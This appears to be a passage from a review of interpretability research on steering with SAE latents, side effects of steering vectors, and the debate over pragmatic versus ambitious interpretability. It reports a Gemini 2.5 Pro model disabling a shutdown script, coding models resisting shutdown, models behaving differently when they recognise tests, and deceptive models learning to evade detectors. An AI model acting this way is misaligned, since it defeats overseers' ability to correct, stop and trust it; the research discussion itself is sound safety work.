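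In Gemma 2 9B, the selected latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA models at several of the 11 sites, but below prompting. A random sample of latents with their usual automatic labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so a more lenient test does not explain the improvement. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their usual labels, so choosing better latents helped, as did labeling them better.

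The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench, where the models had to learn more complex concepts than tags like "baseball". Prompting did better with the simpler tags, so LoRA might have too. The researchers answer that simpler labels can't be the whole explanation, because the latents nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label.

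It is unclear whether the improvement comes from purity. The heavy penalty for false alarms favours latents that are seldom active on posts without the tag, meaning latents that are pure with respect to that tag. But no mixed direction went through the same selection for comparison. Using a sparser SAE, with only about ten active latents per token, also had little effect, although sparsity is supposed to make latents pure.

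This method also loses the SAE's main advantage because it requires labelled examples of the concept. A researcher could use those examples to train a direction with a method like ReFT-r1 instead. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.40 at the two layers of the same model, and LoRA scored 0.60 and 0.58.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

If purity helps with steering, SAEs whose latents are easier to interpret should steer better on average. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 SAEs, using five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three small models. They measured steering by the AxBench score, and interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted which texts would activate them.

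They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, one asks whether the more interpretable SAE is also the better one for steering:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The tau was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% if the two properties were unrelated. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and slightly negative among the least sparse. But each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, and only the tau for the sparsest was clearly different from zero.

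Even the modest overall correlation may exaggerate the role of purity. The steering test apparently used the automatic descriptions as its target concepts. A bad description would then lower both the interpretability score, because it predicts the latent's activity poorly, and the steering score, because the judge looks for the wrong concept. Differences in description quality could therefore produce such a correlation even if purity had no effect on steering.

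As in the rebuttal, steering success depended heavily on the choice of latents. Wang and colleagues amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Keeping only the latents with a large effect more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, for example from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. But selecting latents this way doesn't require anyone to be able to describe them. OpenAI's researchers similarly found the "toxic persona" latent by steering with it before they described what it meant.

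Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation with interpretability disappears after this selection (tau = −0.07), and they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. The result doesn't quite support this, because tau was computed on the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's score, not on the score after selection. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.36 gains only 80% but steers much better. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still have steered better after selection.

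### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Averages like these hide differences between individual latents. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and the basic results held up. One latent responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

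Other latents had misleading labels. One was labelled "references to coffee" but also responded to the start of the word "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This latent is arguably pure, since it seems to stand for the letters "coff", and suppressing it has the effect one would expect from that. But someone who trusted the label and suppressed the latent to stop the model from mentioning coffee would not expect the model to avoid "coffin" too.

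A latent for drinks was active after "cup of" and "drank", even if the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. A few latents were active on almost every token, including one labelled as being about climate change that was active on 97% of them. Three latents in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects when used for steering.

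The effect also depended on steering strength in odd ways. Without steering, the model's answer for its favourite sport was baseball. Weak steering with a tennis latent changed the answer to soccer, and it became tennis only when the researchers doubled the strength. With a latent for coffee's effects on health, the model's choice was coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6. At strength 8, the grammar of its output began to break down.

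Ronge and colleagues selected these examples and do not estimate how common such latents are. The examples also seem to show only one output per setting, with the random seed fixed. The model picks its words partly at random, so a small change in the probabilities can turn "baseball" into "soccer" even if the latent is unrelated to soccer. Running each prompt many times with different seeds would show whether the latent really causes the shift to soccer. The label problem is more serious, because the "coff" latent behaved consistently but not as its label suggested.

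Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers who want control should worry less about what a latent represents and more about how reliably they can predict its effect on the output. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs after careful trials even if nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

### Suppressing the awareness of a test

Safety auditors use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it then misbehaves more. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the amount of misbehaviour it measured changed. In the similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, steering with unrelated directions also had some effect, so part of any increase may come simply from disturbing the model.

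Purity matters here because the auditors want to draw a conclusion from the effect. Suppose that a is the direction for awareness of being tested, b is the direction for caution about harmful acts, and both have length 1 and are at right angles. The auditors' vector mixes the two:

v = 0.8a + 0.6b

This could happen if the prompts about tests also tended to describe dangerous situations. The vector v has length 1 as well, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Steering against it at strength 5 gives

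h′ = h − 5v = h − 4a − 3b

Steering moves awareness, the target, by 4, but it also moves caution by 3. If the model now misbehaves more, it may have behaved well earlier only because it suspected a test. But it may also be misbehaving because the auditors made it less cautious, in which case its earlier good behaviour was genuine.

Steering along random directions would not distinguish these explanations. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with b, so steering along it at strength 5 would change caution by only about 0.1. This control measures the general damage from steering but not the side effect on caution. A better control would be to steer against b alone at strength 3. If this increased misbehaviour just as much, the auditors could not attribute the increase to test awareness.

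The better control requires a separate vector for caution, but not a complete list of pure features. The auditors still have to think of caution as a possible explanation. Splitting v into readable parts might reveal a bystander concept they hadn't considered, so a dictionary of latents could help even if its latents worked poorly for steering.

### How much harm does a mixture do?

Once the auditors know about b, they can remove it from v:

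v − 0.6b = 0.8a

Steering along the remaining direction at strength 5 still moves the target by 4 but no longer moves the bystander. In practice, anyone using this method would have to estimate b from examples and could remove only the bystanders they knew about.

The number of unrelated features also matters. The part of v that does not point towards the target has a length of 0.6, and it could consist of 36 unrelated features with a weight of 0.1 each, because 36 × 0.1² = 0.6². Steering at strength 5 would then move each of them by 0.5 instead of moving a single one by 3. If the model ignores small changes, as it must under superposition, this mixture might do almost no harm. A purity measure that only compared each vector with the target would score both at 0.8.

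Small changes to many features could also add up, for example if all 36 made the model slightly less careful. So neither the purity of a steering vector nor the number of other features it changes determines how much harm it does.

### Why pure directions have side effects too

Steering changes the activation at one layer, and later layers compute with the result. If they use the target concept to compute other things, those will change too, even if the steering direction carries only that concept. For example, a model steered to be brief has less room for details and caveats, so it may seem less knowledgeable.

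A simple calculation shows that a mixed direction can even have fewer side effects than a pure one. Let a and b again be a target and a bystander. Suppose that the later layers act on them like a matrix W that leaves b unchanged but turns the target partly against the bystander:

Wa = a − 0.75b

Wb = b

Steering along the pure direction a at strength 4 changes the final activation by

4Wa = 4a − 3b

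The target moves by 4, but the bystander moves by −3. Steering along v = 0.8a + 0.6b at strength 5 gives

5Wv = 4(a − 0.75b) + 3b = 4a

The target again moves by 4, but the bystander doesn't move, because the b in the mixture exactly cancels the effect a has on it through the later layers. These numbers are convenient, and a different W could make the mixture much worse than the pure direction. A researcher who wants few side effects should therefore look for a direction whose final effect is pure, whether or not the direction is pure where it enters the model.

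This may be one reason ReFT-r1 does better than SAE latents. ReFT-r1 is trained on the direction's effect on the text, so its training takes the later layers into account. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct the activations of its own layer.

### Which behaviours change together?

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three of the methods use differences between average activations, and two use principal components. The researchers steered the models to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or be less biased, then tested them on 18 datasets covering these and other behaviours.

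To measure side effects, they took all the datasets that did not concern the target behaviour and calculated

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

If steering changes performance on one of four such datasets by 10 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, the entanglement is √(100/4) = 5 points. Improvements count as much as declines, so entanglement measures how much else changed but not whether the model became less safe.

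Social behaviours (such as flattering users and needlessly prolonging conversations) and normative judgement (moral dilemmas and political opinions) changed the most. Entanglement for these two groups was over 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. For reasoning, it was below 2 points in every case.

Suppressing refusals also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to keep users talking. Llama became much more likely to agree with toxic statements and did much worse on moral dilemmas, but Qwen hardly changed on either. Steering against hallucinations shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. A developer can't assume that a side effect found in one model will appear in another, or even that it will go in the same direction.

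The side effects of steering also depended on the method. In Llama, vectors from two methods both reduced the kind of hallucination they targeted, in which the model makes claims that neither the prompt nor its training data supports. One vector also reduced a second kind, in which the model contradicts the text it was given, but the other made that kind worse.

Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may explain this. If safety-related features overlap, steering along one also moves the others. They did not measure whether each of their vectors carries one concept, or test any SAE latents. The results would also fit directions that do carry one concept but whose effects spread in later layers.

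Two precautions reduced the side effects without making the vectors any purer. One was to reject any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Steering against refusals and hallucinations was more effective without this filter, but the entanglement often more than doubled. The other was to steer only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts the steering was meant for. For refusals, this was as effective as steering without the filter and had about as few side effects as steering with it. It worked less well against bias, because the prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones and the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

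### Forecasting the side effects of 67 behaviours

In August 2026, Ong, Sim and colleagues mapped side effects in much more detail in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They chose 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, showing initiative and detecting harmful intent. For each one, they made a vector from the average difference in activations between prompts that encourage the behaviour and prompts that discourage it. They tested the vectors on two sizes of Gemma 3 and on Qwen 2.5 7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for.

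For each of 67 behaviours, the researchers steered at five strengths and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength, or about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. The researchers then fitted a line to see how the rating for behaviour j changed as they steered more strongly towards behaviour i.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. The number of side effects varied a lot between behaviours. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful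 intent affected 9.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. At one end, the model explained more and took more initiative, and at the other it was terse. Length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern is not just a matter of length. When the researchers removed the pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged.

Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several similar measures explained at most 23%. If side effects came from overlaps between vectors, cosine similarity would have predicted them well. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much it would affect refusals, so making a vector perpendicular to that direction would not show that it is safe to use. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which making steering vectors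 perpendicular to each other did not stop the behaviours from interfering.

One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects can depend on which of the two concepts is steered. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A symmetric measure can't predict both effects correctly for these pairs.

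Later layers can easily produce such a pattern, even with pure directions. If Wa = a + 0.5b and Wb = b − 0.5a, pushing a raises b, while pushing b lowers a. Ong and colleagues estimated a matrix of this kind from the model's activations on ordinary text, without any steering. It predicts the activation a few layers after the steering from the activation at the steered layer. They also trained a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering towards i on behaviour j is

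forecast = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

They tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects had not been used to build it, and only on the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised well. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

The forecast was worse at ranking a vector's side effects by size and sign. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between measurements repeated with different prompts. For size alone, how easily the affected behaviour changes in general, regardless of the vector, was a better predictor than the forecast.

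A simpler forecast, rⱼ · vᵢ, leaves out the matrix W and assumes that the later layers pass the push on unchanged. Its rank correlation was lower than the full forecast's in all six comparisons, though by at most 0.13. This supports the idea that later layers cause some of the side effects. But the remaining errors seem to come mainly from the probes, since using the actual change in activations instead of the predicted one improved the forecasts only a little.

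These results all depend on a language model's ratings. A second model largely agreed with them, but human raters who didn't know how the answers had been produced confirmed the ordering for only 4 of 15 important behaviours. The side effects may therefore partly reflect how language models judge text.

Ong and colleagues did not measure purity either, and they used no SAE latents. Some of the 22 to 33 side effects per vector may come from mixed directions and would disappear with purer ones. To find out how many, researchers could steer towards the same behaviours with SAE latents, at strengths that change each target behaviour as much as the original vectors did, and count the side effects again.

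## Should interpretability research still aim for pure and complete features?

Simple tools have matched or beaten SAE latents in most direct comparisons so far, and researchers disagree about what to do next. Some want the field to stop trying to explain models completely and work on whatever helps with safety now. Others expect the simple tools to fail on later models and think only a much deeper understanding would give enough warning. That understanding would include pure and complete features and an account of how they affect one another.

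### The pragmatic argument

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Models now do things that safety researchers could once only predict, such as recognising tests and behaving differently in them, so these problems can be studied directly.
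2. Complete reverse-engineering has made disappointing progress. SAEs leave large errors that show no sign of going away, and networks repair themselves: when researchers switch off one component, others compensate and hide what it did.
3. Partial understanding has been useful anyway.
4. Researchers easily fool themselves about their progress, so they need a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks a goal for future ones.
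5. They should try the simplest methods on this task first and develop new ones only if those fail.

The main example of useful partial understanding is the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, in which a steering vector made from one pair of prompts raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%.

The team calls for proxy tasks because of its own work on SAEs. In 2024 it found designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, but it could not say what the lower error would make possible. It learned more from tasks like the probing study, where SAE probes generalised worse than expected. The team mentions one partial exception, a classifier for personal information that worked better with an SAE, though not on English data alone.

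An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of trying simple methods first. The model was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was just trying to finish the problems. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining its activations. Their explanation may not apply to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

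Google DeepMind still sees a place for ambitious reverse-engineering, which it calls one bet among several, and says it would welcome a complicated method that verifiably did better on a proxy task. Its claim concerns where an additional researcher would do the most good. But it wants to judge ambitious work by the same standard as other work, so an SAE with purer latents would count as progress only if it helped someone accomplish a task.

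The team also distinguishes readable features from complete ones. It suspects that networks have some readable structure, which explains the main reasons for their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It is willing to ignore these rules or to bound their effects, as Greenspan and colleagues hope to do.

### What would deeper understanding add?

Olah wants low-level understanding as a foundation for checking other claims. A researcher who starts from a guess can usually find support for it, because so much of what a network computes correlates with any plausible hypothesis. Mathematicians seldom work directly from axioms, but they can return to them when they doubt a proof, and Olah wants researchers to be able to use small circuits in the same way when studying neural networks.

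A low-level theory can also predict where a high-level rule will fail. The ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that exception requires a theory of the gas's molecules. With a similar theory of neural networks, developers might be able to predict that a deception probe will stop working on their next model. Olah wrote this in May 2023, before Anthropic had published its SAE results, so he was not assessing those results.

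In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two newer reasons for aiming at full understanding. The first is an analogy with debugging. Gao compares simple experiments on a model to debugging a program with printed messages, where each message gives a little information and the overall picture may mislead. Gao likens full understanding to a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. The second reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

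Gao also argues that ambitious work does have objective tests. In one test, someone takes an explanation of a feature, such as "mentions of bridges", and predicts from it alone how active the feature should be on each token. Researchers then run the network with these predictions in place of the real values. The explanation passes if the network performs as well as before.

This test is demanding because it covers several properties that a safety tool may need. If the feature also responds to the word "span", the prediction will be too low there. If the feature misses bridges in French, the prediction will be too high. Both errors can harm performance if the feature has a causal effect. If researchers replaced a whole layer with predictions for its known features, any missing features would also harm performance. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest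 tests of this general kind that researchers can think of, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones.

There has been progress on weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total. Gao and his colleagues have since explained tasks of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To check such a circuit, they replace everything outside it with average values taken over all the training text. This is stricter than averaging over examples of the task, because those averages could still carry information about the task.

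Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to have few connections, while the earlier circuit came from an ordinary model. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. He hopes this work could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that its recurring patterns would help with larger models. DeepMind's team is wary of tiny models because they may have quirks that do not generalise.

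A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because reality is very detailed, models contain much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, since a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If researchers settle for good but imperfect arguments, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the benefits justify the attempt.

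### A brain scan for models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie, a desire for power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also bet that it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

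A scan that finds most problems can have gaps, so it is less demanding than enumerative safety. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the list of features was about 3% complete at best. He also recognised that how to use a full list would remain an open question.

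Amodei's later essays keep the hope but rely on it less. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) presents interpretability as one of four defences, alongside better training, monitoring with public disclosure, and coordination across industry and society. He argues that interpretability is especially valuable because it could in principle let developers work out what a model would do in situations they cannot test. He compares this to opening a watch that still ticks normally and finding a part that is about to break.

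In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he admitted people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside these models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November, still lists how well developers can look inside a model among the things that determine whether they lose control of it. His call for a general slowdown is more drastic than his 2025 suggestion that democracies could use part of a lead over their rivals to give interpretability more time.

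### Can a good score hide a lack of progress?

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that success on a proxy task can stop reflecting progress towards the real goal without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises admissions like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the task when they find one, but doesn't specify who should look, how often, or what should count as a warning.

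These gaps can be hard to see. The Llama lie detectors, for example, had high overall scores even though they failed on spontaneous lies. Ambitious interpretability researchers have the same problem, since even SAEs tied to random directions reconstructed activations well. Gao expects flaws in his own preferred measures too, and plans to replace those measures as flaws appear.

A related complaint is that focusing on a metric can lead researchers to drop a method that teaches them a lot about the model because an easier one scores better. Methods that look inside a model usually take more work than prompting, but both are scored on the same task.

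Google DeepMind replies that a task can measure understanding itself. The auditing game does this, and so does any prediction that could turn out false. For example, researchers studying hallucinations with an SAE came across latents that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a person or thing in the prompt. They predicted that steering with these latents would change whether the model answered, and it did. Steering could make the model invent facts about things it did not know, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. This test did not require the latents to beat another method.

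This only partly answers the objection. The DeepMind team also believes that most safety-relevant results from today's models are about methods, and it insists on comparing those methods with simpler alternatives. Even in the hallucination study, the team values the evidence that SAEs can discover things more than the discoveries themselves.

Others object that it is hard to plan a breakthrough by working backwards from its intended use. A commenter on the DeepMind essay points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Olah similarly expects that, at this early stage, researchers will achieve more by following their curiosity and taste than by reasoning backwards from safety goals.

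Google DeepMind agrees that part of the field should work this way, but thinks too many researchers already do. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a way to test the results. One project it describes would have broken this rule, because researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. The team admits that starting from a proxy task might have led nowhere here. Newton and Darwin are weaker evidence, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded.

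### How much time is there?

Google DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. It would want frequent tests even with twenty years left. One defender of ambitious work, commenting on Gao's essay, is content with approaches that might produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

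Amodei's estimate of five to ten years, counted from his 2025 essay, gives 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, developers would have to rely on simpler tools for several years. This argument for pragmatism would be weaker if AI developed more slowly.

Automating the research could also speed it up. But Olah warns that if AI systems do the auditing, interpretability may lose part of its value, which comes from failing in different situations than other safety measures do.

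### Average and worst cases

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He now sees a high chance of a moderate benefit, rather than the low chance of an enormous one he saw before. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help, as long as other safety measures fill the gaps.

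Whether this is enough depends on which concepts the tools miss. If a concept for deception is among the 90% they can detect, three independent checks that each miss it 10% of the time will catch it with 99.9% probability, but no number of checks will catch it if it is among the other 10%. Other safety measures help if they fail independently. Three such measures that each miss 1 in 10 deceptive models will together miss 1 in 1,000. But if any model that can evade one measure can evade them all, they will still miss 1 in 10.

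The way developers respond to an alarm matters too. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a detector catches 90% of these without any false alarms. If developers discard the models it flags, the share of deceptive models among those that pass is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If developers instead train each flagged model until the detector stops flagging it, the deceptive ones may just learn to evade detection, and their share could stay at 10%. The defender of ambitious work thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. With deeper understanding, developers might correct the cause of the deception instead of suppressing its signs.

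Purity alone would not stop a model from evading detection. A latent reads one direction, as a linear probe does, and a model could learn to avoid activating it. Completeness would help more, because it would leave fewer parts of the model where deception could go unnoticed.

### Will future models be harder to read?

Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping the methods last long enough. A commenter on his essay imagines a model that encrypts its thoughts and passes every test until it is too late. Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. Some future models may reason in vectors instead of words, but the team would rather wait until it is clearer what those models look like.

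The Gemini investigation depended on reasoning that people could read. Nanda told Wiblin that readable reasoning is extremely convenient but fragile, and GPT-6 Astra's terser reasoning under monitoring supports his view. Its fragility is a reason to look at activations, but not in itself a reason to want pure features.

An SAE's dictionary doesn't automatically carry over to a new model either, but knowledge about features might. Olah hoped that many features are universal, meaning that they recur in different models, so that each one researchers identify helps them begin to understand the next model. He thought features were likely universal to some extent, although his clearest examples came from vision models.

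### Agreement on causal tests

The practical disagreement may be small. The commenter who called full understanding unattainable still wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they are more likely to work for future systems that are very different from today's. Gao values exploration but also thinks good empirical feedback is essential.

Both sides also want researchers to test their explanations by intervening on the model. Nanda described one method, activation patching, to Wiblin. Researchers ask a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Babe Ruth played, then copy one component's activations from the Jordan run into the Ruth run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that component probably carries the relevant fact.

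Even an experiment like this can mislead. Nanda's example is a well-known study in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But later work found that such a model could also name Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace if the prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower first. The edit had apparently added a signal for Rome strong enough to override everything else. Both explanations predict the directions to Rome, so researchers needed the unrelated question to tell them apart.

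The two sides ask for different kinds of causal evidence. Google DeepMind wants an intervention to have a predicted effect on behaviour. It would be more impressed by a vector that makes a model blackmail people more often than by a latent with some causal effect and a label about tests. A single direction can pass this test even if it came from an incomplete dictionary. Gao wants to show that everything outside the explanation can be removed without changing the behaviour. This requires the explanation to be complete, but only for that behaviour.

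It is unclear whether such local explanations could support a claim about everything a model does. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asks whether there might be a good explanation of a model's behavior on every small region of inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. To show that such a model never deceives anyone, researchers would need to explain every region separately.
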